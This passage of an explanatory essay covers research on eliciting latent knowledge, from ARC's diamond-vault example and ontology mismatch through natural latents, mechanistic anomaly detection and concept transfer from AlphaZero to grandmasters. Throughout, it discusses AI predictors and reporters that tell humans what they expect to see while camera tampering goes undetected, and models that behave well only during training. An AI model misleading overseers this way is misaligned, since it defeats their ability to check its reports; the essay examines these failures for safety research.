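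ARC's researchers proposed having a person, with AI help, play the same training game. The search would give this person whatever information produced the best score, including the translation and the tricks. When the owner later needed a true answer, the person could use the translation and ignore the tricks. The researchers thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work. The person would also need the information in a form they could understand, which might take more resources than training a reporter that used it directly.

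## When the best model lacks human concepts

Imitative generalization gives people whatever information most improves their predictions, but to label a theft, they also have to know where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the search for this information would add to the human's model, for example by explaining how transistors behave, and leave concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. Their counterexample is an *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of basic concepts a person or model uses to represent the world, and the model that best predicts what the camera shows may not contain the human concepts.

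### A better score without a diamond

In the earlier example, the claim about the camera's memory fault let people give each of 50 outcomes a probability of 0.9, for a net gain of 22.5 nats. Suppose the search also finds a large table of numbers and a rule that combines them with a list of commands to predict the picture. People can follow the rule, but nothing in the table stands for an object in the room. They give the table prior odds of about 1 in 22,000, which subtracts 10 nats from the net gain. Using the table, they can give each outcome a probability of 0.99.

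Net gain: 50 × ln(0.99/0.5) − 10 = 24.2

The search therefore selects the table. It would have selected the memory fault with 32 runs or fewer, but each further run adds to the evidence for the table, which leads by 44.6 nats after 500. A human prior that penalises the table more heavily would only delay its selection, because the penalty needed to exclude it grows from 11.7 nats with 50 runs to 54.6 nats with 500.

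A person with the table predicts the picture almost perfectly. But when asked where the diamond is, they can only look at the picture and rely on their old beliefs, which make it 99.4% likely that the diamond is there. They label the bad plan "yes", and training rewards a reporter that simulates them.

The new model might also keep the old words but change what they mean. "Diamond" could come to mean whatever makes a diamond appear on screen, since tracking that helps predict what the camera will show. Under that meaning, "the diamond is in the vault" is true in 98.1% of runs of the bad plan, although the real diamond survives in only 5%. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad as losing the word, and worse if nobody notices the change.

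ARC's worst case is a world in which AI systems quickly learn broad, very useful models that people can't understand, and developers have strong reasons to use them. ARC therefore set aside a reply that a builder might make, that people need gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors and can rely on their own understanding of everything else.

### What a mismatch might look like

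The standard example is a model that uses more fundamental physics than people do, representing only atoms where people think of solid objects and fluids. ARC's researchers don't expect this kind of mismatch, and they think people could translate between the two descriptions fairly easily if it occurred.

Even so, the translation can get long. Suppose a reporter has to output the number of people in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the reporter needs only a few definitions. It needs more if the predictor represents molecules, and still more if it represents atoms or fields. The human simulator stays the same size in every case, so a penalty on complexity may eventually favour it.

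A model could also use higher-level abstractions than people do. It might predict social change from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual wants or believes. Those principles would still have consequences for individuals, and the model should be able to predict what each person will say. A reporter attached to it could then learn to give people's likely answers instead of translating the principles.

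Christiano and colleagues at ARC worry most about messy mismatches, which have no simple description. A model's habits of reasoning might be mixed up with its beliefs, or it might reason directly from a mass of correlations that has no hierarchy of parts and wholes. They give few examples because they are mainly concerned with models that people lack the language to discuss. They do point to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but could not recognise many others. Those models might have been using mostly human concepts that nobody had identified yet. They might also have done some of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation, and later models might be harder to understand.

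In a model of atoms, people at least know to look for the ones that make up the diamond, but they may not know what would count as finding it in a mass of correlations. ARC does not claim that this will happen, and considers the more optimistic stories plausible too. Its researchers call the task of matching the two models *ontology identification*, and could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

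### The code of the universe

The builder may still have options when the new model lacks familiar concepts. People may be unable to discover the model by doing science within the budget, but they can examine its internals once gradient descent has found it.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of our own universe. In their example, aliens who are simulating us hand over their program, a computer to run it on, and the renderer that turns the simulation into a video of us walking around and talking. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules unaided, but by running the program, people might match its variables to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might seem obviously correct once they found it, and they could use it to train a reporter.

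No developer could wait that long, but ARC wanted only to be convinced that people could do it with enough time. Its researchers were still dissatisfied, because the story leaves unclear how people would recognise the right match. They wanted a procedure that works for any model the breaker might propose. Without one, the builder still faces the original problem, in which a person studies a model that predicts well and tries to work out which part of it represents the diamond. A naive search for the answer may again find the human simulator.

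The task is also easier in the thought experiment than in the vault. The code is a deeper physics, and the renderer shows people the objects they want to find, while the vault's owner has only the camera's picture. In every run that people have checked, matching "diamond" to whatever puts a diamond on screen would seem as obviously correct as matching it to the actual diamond.

### Training the predictor to use human concepts

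Holden Karnofsky, who commented on drafts of ARC's report, suggested preventing the mismatch instead of repairing it. The predictor would score higher in training if people who examined its internals found them easier to understand. A network with recognisable neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score higher than one whose neurons matched no familiar concept.

Cotra replied that the method would be uncompetitive if the best predictor was incomprehensible. She accepted that it might work in practice if using human concepts reduced performance only slightly and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind of model. But ARC wanted a method that didn't depend on such an agreement.

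Karnofsky asked why this objection didn't apply equally to ARC's other ideas, such as penalties on the reporter, since they also push training away from the solution that needs the least computation. Xu answered that those penalties don't affect the predictor. ARC hopes that training the reporter will take perhaps 10% as much computation as training the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 units and the reporter takes 10, a penalty that doubles the reporter's computation raises the total only from 110 units to 120. If restricting the predictor to human concepts meant it needed 50% more computation to reach the same accuracy, the total would rise to 160.

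Christiano objected that nobody knew how to write the score. Rewarding interesting neurons would produce neurons designed to look interesting. The score would have to require that the neurons contribute to the predictions, and he knew of no definition that did this properly. He thought the proposal might succeed if the people examining the network were good enough, but then most of the work would be making them that good. To meet ARC's standard, someone would have to show that for every alien model there is a comprehensible one with similar complexity and the same behaviour.

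Cotra's and Christiano's objections would need different answers. Experiments could measure how much performance a model loses by using human concepts, but none of the participants offered an estimate. The loss would be small if good predictors learn human concepts anyway.

### Concepts that any good model would contain

Some researchers expect very different minds that learn to predict the world to end up with roughly the same concepts, because the world's structure favours certain concepts. This is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth has developed.

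In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude from everyday evidence that a large degree of convergence in concepts is normal. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks contain many structures that seem to represent human concepts, and researchers can graft parts of one network onto another. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when this convergence is guaranteed.

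They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables of their own, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. In the vault, Alice would be the owner and Bob the predictor. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever model he uses, so that someone who knew the value of Λᴮ could in principle calculate Λᴬ. The theorem uses three conditions:

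- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, which are independent once its value is known.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λᴬ, and so is X₂ alone.

If the agents agree on the observables and both hidden variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when Λᴬ also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Thermometers in two distant parts of the gas give the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one part from the detailed state of the other.

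The exact case has a short proof in information theory, the language that *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses for an alternative proof. Let H stand for uncertainty and I for shared information. Redundancy means that Λᴬ can be written both as f₁(X₁) and as f₂(X₂), so

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λᴮ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) = 0

The inequality holds because functions of X₁ and X₂ can't share more information than X₁ and X₂ themselves. The last step follows from mediation, so Alice's variable has no uncertainty left once Bob's is known. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice needs a variable that she could work out from either.

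Wentworth and Lorell's example of an approximate case is a biased coin flipped 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Suppose Bob tracks the coin's exact bias, while Alice only distinguishes coins that land mostly heads from coins that land mostly tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches give different answers in fewer than 2% of cases, so Alice's concept is close to redundant. Bob may not have this concept, but anyone who knows the bias can nearly always tell which answer Alice would give.

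The theorem is a reason for optimism about messy mismatches, because it holds however strange Bob's variable is. But it guarantees only that a translation exists. Bob could scramble his variable with an unbreakable code, and Alice's variable would still be a function of it. The theorem also gives no reason to expect training to find the translation instead of the human simulator.

It also isn't clear that the diamond's presence is a natural latent in the cases that matter. Let X₁ be the camera's picture. In the human's original model of the bad plan, seeing the picture reduces the uncertainty about the diamond from 0.47 bits to 0.04 on average, so the diamond is nearly redundant. In the predictor's model, the picture reduces it only from 0.286 bits to 0.285. The owner could choose other observables, such as a scale under the pedestal, but if a thief had overlooked the scale, the owner could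 read it directly. Averaged over all the vault's runs, the diamond might still come close to satisfying the conditions, because tampering is rare. But an approximate guarantee allows the translation to fail in the runs with tampering.

Natural latents don't always exist, either. An exact one exists only if some quantity accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common and can be determined from either one alone.

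Imitative generalization would help with the first condition, since people who adopt the predictor's model would predict the same observations. Their predictions probably wouldn't match the predictor's exactly. According to a comment in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, the theorems don't always hold when the agents agree only approximately, but a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from data, does.

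### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers have tested convergence more directly by comparing neural networks with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

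One common test compares nearest neighbours. Researchers give two networks the same inputs and, for each input, list the ten others that each network represents most similarly to it. If the two lists share four inputs, the overlap is 40%. The test doesn't require the networks to use the same internal coordinates.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain. But it finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to, and notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. The comparison with brains matters more for the vault's owner than comparisons between networks, because two networks could share concepts that no person has. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives some predictions from the hypothesis. If brains share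 the common representation, larger models should match brain activity better than smaller ones, and models that handle both images and text should do better than models that handle only one.

Other work questions how much of the similarity is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a conference paper by Gröger and colleagues, challenged the original measurements. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the criticism is that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as models grow.

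In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that much of the similarity in how vision and language models relate inputs to one another remained after calibration, both among near neighbours and across the whole data set. The similarity was generally greater for larger models, but it became much weaker as the measure required a closer match in the actual distances.

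Similar representations may also be poor evidence that models use them in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with similar representations still reasoned differently. Some of the similarity arose because the models spread their attention thinly over the input on hard problems. This fits poorly with the idea that models are converging on reality, because they should then agree most where they represent it successfully.

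These studies make a completely alien ontology less likely, at least for the subjects they cover. They reassure the vault's owner much less, because their measures are averages. Suppose two predictors process 1,000 clips, of which 10 involve tampering, and their lists of neighbours overlap by 80% on ordinary clips and not at all on the tampered ones. The average overlap is 79.2%, barely below the 80% it would be if the tampered clips were like the rest. Two predictors could also agree on every clip because both group clips by what the screen shows. The vault's predictor is a *world model*, which forecasts the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers had hardly examined convergence in such models.

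### Explanations that nobody has to understand

ARC responded to the mismatch by looking for a different kind of explanation. By October 2024, when Jacob Hilton published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, it had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report. It was looking for *heuristic explanations*, mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does, which a computer could find and use without a person reading them.

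Hilton gave the reason in a discussion of the post. Researchers usually explain a network's internals in ordinary language. Under worst-case assumptions, such explanations must eventually fail, because an AI will have concepts that people have no words for. He thought this might already be a problem with current models. People can sometimes invent words for a model's concepts, but ARC wanted a method that would work even when they can't.

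Such an explanation still has to distinguish a real diamond from a false picture of one. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that predicts a camera will show a smiling face. The prediction may be based on light reflecting from a face in front of the lens, or on someone tampering with the camera. A good enough explanation of the ordinary case won't cover the case of tampering.

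*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would use this difference. In the vault, a computer would find an explanation of why the predictor expects to see a diamond in runs where the diamond is known to be safe. For each new plan, it would check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction, and raise an alarm if not. Nobody would have to find a "diamond" node or learn about the memory fault. But the alarm would show only that something was unusual, so a new lamp that changed the reflections might also set it off. One ARC researcher has named false alarms among his biggest worries about the method.

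ARC chose heuristic explanations over proofs because a proof must account for every possible interaction between the parts of a network. With a heuristic explanation, researchers can assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. The conclusion may change if someone finds a pattern.

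The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed *surprise accounting* as a way to compare explanations without asking people which they find clearest. It adds the information needed to state an explanation to the surprise that remains once you have it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of logic gates that has eight yes-or-no inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. The table gives the surprise in bits as the explanation includes more of the circuit's structure.

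| Structure pointed out | To state the explanation | Left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it takes only one bit of information and removes much of the surprise. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps by itself, but together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them must be TRUE.

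The total resembles the score in imitative generalization, but no human has to judge how plausible the explanation is or use it to make predictions. Even a long table of memorised facts counts as a good explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

### Where the programme stood in 2026

The change solved one problem but revealed others. Dmitry Vaintrob, whose criticism Hilton called probably the best he had read, objected that ARC had based a large plan on an idea with little evidence. He expected understanding to come from studying real networks and developing suitable language for each phenomenon. Hilton was comfortable defending a mathematical approach in general but was less sure about ARC's particular assumptions. He also pointed out that explaining networks through stories had done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob thought this test was unfair because,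 by the same standard, Darwin's theory would have had no value until someone used it to breed better crops.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a former ARC researcher, raises a different problem. Some facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation within a network, so the method must accept them without one. But it might then also accept "this model always behaves well when asked to" without explanation, and fail to detect a model that behaves well only during training.

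Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. It now accepts only facts about the data as given and tries to explain everything the network computes from them. It also prefers simple facts, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. For a network with a trillion parameters, he expects an explanation of roughly a trillion parameters. No person could read that, so the new programme no longer aims to improve human understanding in the sense that ARC's earlier strategies required.

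By then the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had results for networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, describes a method that estimates such a network's average output from its weights, by calculating how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer. For simple layered networks, it reaches a given accuracy more efficiently, on average over random weights, than the obvious method of running the network on many random inputs.

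ARC had much less to report about trained networks, which have structure that random weights lack. In the same account, ARC says that it does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign. Work on anomaly detection was mostly on hold because nobody had managed to turn it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

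In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is running the organisation again, describes its work as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be true, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. The second bet restates ARC's earlier question about gradient descent and science. In the earlier example, explaining a regularity to people took five times as much computation as learning it. Christiano hopes that gradient descent can reduce the computation needed if it searches for explanations too, now that they don't have to suit a human reader. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses people at most work. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within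 6 to 12 months.

ARC's plan still relies on human concepts in one place, the definition of a catastrophe. With anomaly detection on hold, ARC mainly hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. Someone first has to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a computer to recognise one, a task that *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the most neglected part of the agenda. In the vault example, a definition based on the camera's picture would fail to flag the bad plan, and one based on the diamond would again require someone to identify how the predictor's model represents the diamond.

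## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

ARC stopped looking for explanations that people could read, but other researchers still hope people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a model's internals. They have tried this in chess, where programs have long played better than any person.

### Using a model as a microscope

Evan Hubinger described one version of this hope, *microscope AI*, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the internals of neural networks, called the account accurate. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, work out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves without ever letting the model act. With Google Translate, for example, a microscope would give people all the knowledge of language the system had learned in order to translate, rather than just its translations.

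In the vault, people would study the predictor, discover that certain commands corrupt the camera's memory, and plan the building's defence themselves. No planner would search for actions whose video looks good, so nothing would select plans because they exploit the fault. But people would also lose the planner's speed and skill. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act. He had some hope that the field might change direction, or that a group of developers with a long lead could rely on microscopes for a while.

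The proposal also requires people to understand what they find. Olah expected this to get harder, then easier, then harder again as models improve. He thought very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. He expected concepts to become clearer as models approach human ability, then to stay sharply defined but grow increasingly alien beyond it. Hubinger thought an overseer with AI help might be able to understand even those concepts. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, Olah could only speculate, but he hoped people could understand its concepts with enough effort.

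Studies of chess programs give some support to both parts of this view. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many correspondences between human chess concepts and the internals of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength.

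### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, given by another list, v. The sum v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … measures how strongly the concept is present in a position.

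Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences. From a given position, the search finds a best line of play and several worse ones. If a concept is the reason for the best line, it should be more strongly present there than in a worse line. The researchers therefore look for the v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

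Here zₜ⁺ comes from the better line and zₜ⁻ from the worse one. Minimising the sum sets most entries of v to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Setting every entry of v to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the better line also has to score higher by some margin.

As an invented example, suppose each position has only two numbers. The better line goes through (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the worse line goes through (1, 1) and (1, 3), so the differences between them are (2, 0) and (3, −1). If the better line must lead by at least 1 at each step, the smallest v that works is (0.5, 0), which gives leads of 1 and 1.5. The second number isn't needed to separate the lines, so its weight in v is 0.

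Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates almost equally, because its choice between them may be arbitrary. They also compare the best line with worse lines that branch off at different moves, which makes v less likely to mix several ideas.

The researchers focused on two late layers of the network where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games lacked. In one of these layers, the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The boards themselves varied about equally (728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for grandmasters'), so the difference arose inside the network. This is only a rough sign of extra knowledge, because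 an independent direction may not correspond to a useful idea.

### What the filters removed

The search produces many directions that are useless or already familiar. To find difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. The researchers then kept only concepts that passed two further tests.

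A concept had to be *teachable* to another network. For each concept, the researchers collected *prototypes*, positions in which the same v separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it to match the finished program on some prototypes and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach.

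This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link this figure to their rule for choosing a student, so it doesn't mean that networks failed to learn that share of the concepts. Some candidates may have been so familiar that no suitable student was left, and others may have applied to only one position.

To test whether a concept was *novel*, the researchers tried to rebuild v from the main directions found in human games, and again from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games:

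novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 24 passed the teachability stage and about 17 also passed this one. A concept that passes fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but someone may still have thought of it before.

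### Four grandmasters

The final experiment taught four grandmasters in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. The lesson had a fixed time limit because the players had little time.

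An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and they couldn't have done so by remembering the answers, because the final puzzles were new. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, no differently on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The average is therefore less than three standard errors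 above zero, not the seven implied by the reported figure. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

The researchers describe no control group of players. The final puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the lesson may have encouraged players to consider stranger moves. The researchers think the second effect is less likely in such experienced players, who look for unobvious moves anyway, but they can't rule it out. A control group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested concepts. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the student networks. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been good general chess lessons as well as lessons in particular concepts, which is a reason to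 want a control group for people too.

Two puzzles illustrate one of the concepts the players were trying to learn. In the first, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The benefit of the detour becomes clear only several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced, but the advance exposes Black's king and leaves White better. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

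Schut and colleagues say it is unclear what the two puzzles have in common. Each uses ideas that chess players know, in a combination they would not normally consider. The researchers tried to describe the concept by measuring its connections to familiar ones, such as how much space White controls, but they warn that their descriptions may miss part of it. If the lesson did work, the player learned to use a concept that neither the player nor the researchers could fully state. That would be encouraging for anyone who worries that people lack the words for a model's concepts. But it would still be unclear exactly what the player learned, just as a label for a feature of a protein model can fit every known case and still be wrong.

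### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The grandmasters had only a limited time with AlphaZero's ideas, whereas professional Go players have had years to learn from programs stronger than themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other very strong programs became available in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined over 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game.

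They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, a program that plays better than any person:

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move scores 97%. The average score changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before, and this move began to come earlier.

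These novel moves improved most. Before the strong programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which left novel moves 0.09 points behind. These small changes are per move, and they can add up because a player makes up to 30 of the 60 moves in the sample.

Players might have done this by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

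- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. Quality also rose among the 60% that did not.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players also improved on the moves they made just after an opponent had departed from the program's line.
- The rise in novelty barely changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs and dated them just before the change, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new.

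Whole memorised sequences therefore can't explain all of the improvement. But the tests don't show that players came to understand the program's reasons. A player could learn that a certain corner invasion usually works and apply it in positions the program never showed them, without understanding why it works. The study also compares different periods, so other changes in how professionals trained could have contributed. And because quality was measured using a program, the results strictly show that players moved closer to playing the moves that strong programs rate highly.

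The Go players could see a program's moves and its estimates of who was winning, but they had no special method for reading the network's internals. They also had a reason to keep practising. This suggests that people can learn some of what a strong model knows from its outputs alone, at least where they can try out what they have learned thousands of times. When a diamond theft uses a fault that people don't know about, they can't practise in this way, because they can't find out after each attempt whether the diamond is gone.

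### New words and teaching by conversation

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid the need for a common language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and language models need to develop such a language. They propose *neologisms*, new words for precise concepts that people want to teach a model or learn from it. A useful word should be general enough to apply in many situations but still convey something precise. To show that the idea can work, they introduced one word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes them more varied.

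These demonstrations test whether a word changes what a model does, and they use concepts people already understood, length and variety. Teaching a person a concept that only the model has is harder and needs a different test. The grandmaster experiment suggests having people study examples of the new word and then say whether it applies to cases they had not seen.

A new word can also end up attached to the wrong concept, just as a label on a feature can. The vault's owner would learn the word only from examples of tampering that people had already caught, so the meaning the owner learned might not cover the memory fault.

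Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that the model do the teaching. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model talks with a person over many turns, keeps track of what the person understands, and uses this to help them understand the model better. It could find out which step confused the person and choose the next example accordingly. Schut and colleagues had wanted something similar for chess, in which players could try their own move against AlphaZero and see its reply.

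AlphaZero answers a bad move with the best reply it can find, and the player can see the result on the board, whereas someone talking with a language model has to trust what the model says about itself. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may sacrifice completeness for interaction, which makes it less suitable when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive, as in much of what ARC worries about. They also expect evaluation to be difficult, because the person's replies are part of the procedure. Two people would have different conversations, so a good result might depend as much on the student as on the method.

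Other researchers have begun to develop explanations for AI readers. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents improve statistical models to make them easier for language models to interpret. Its interpretability tests also use language models, and the paper leaves open how well the tests predict what people would understand. Schut and colleagues' study gives a small indication that AI and human learners can differ, since all 13 concepts had passed a test with a student network, but on 5 of them the grandmaster did no better after the lesson.

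### From the chessboard to the vault

Some of the chess results bear on ARC's objection that explanation is too slow. The student network learned from a small set of examples what would have taken it thousands of training steps to discover by itself. In the invented figures used earlier, explaining a regularity took five times as much computation as learning it, but passing on a concept may take far less effort than discovering it when the student resembles its teacher. However, the researchers first had to find the concepts and reject most of them, and people may not be able to learn from examples as well as a network does.

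The experiment also depended on the grandmasters and AlphaZero having the same full view of the board, the same rules and the same goal. When AlphaZero's move looked wrong, a player could follow the continuation and see why it worked. In the vault, an owner who follows the bad plan to the end sees a diamond on the screen, as the predictor forecast, so the result gives the owner no reason to look further.

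The concept-finding method would run into the same difficulty. AlphaZero rates lines of play by how likely they are to win, which the players also care about, whereas the predictor only forecasts video. If developers compared plans whose videos looked good with plans whose videos looked bad, the search might well find a direction that represents "a diamond appears on screen". To find the direction for the diamond itself, they could compare runs in which it was safe with runs in which it was stolen. But for all the runs that people can label correctly, both directions satisfy the condition v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻. Runs that use the memory fault would distinguish the two directions, but people mislabel those runs.

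The filters suited a study meant to show that people could learn something from AlphaZero, because the researchers could discard almost every candidate and still succeed with a handful. For safety, however, the owner has to learn the particular fact that makes undetectable tampering possible. If that fact were among the candidates and no more likely than the others to survive, it would have about a 1 in 57 chance of reaching the lesson at the rates in the chess study. The filters could have removed less useful knowledge than this rate implies, since many rejected candidates were probably familiar or useless, but nothing in the procedure makes dangerous concepts more likely to survive. A concept spread over many weak correlations would be especially easy to lose, because the search is biased towards directions with few non-zero entries.

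Even when a lesson includes a concept, people may not learn it well enough to label examples correctly. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, four of the best players in the world still missed 27 of 51 puzzles. A chess position allows dozens of moves, so these questions were much harder than "Is the diamond there?", and the players had limited time to learn. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because they suspected that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and thought other people might need to be taught differently. A vault operator would also have to recognise the memory fault among ordinary plans, without being told that a given plan was a puzzle.
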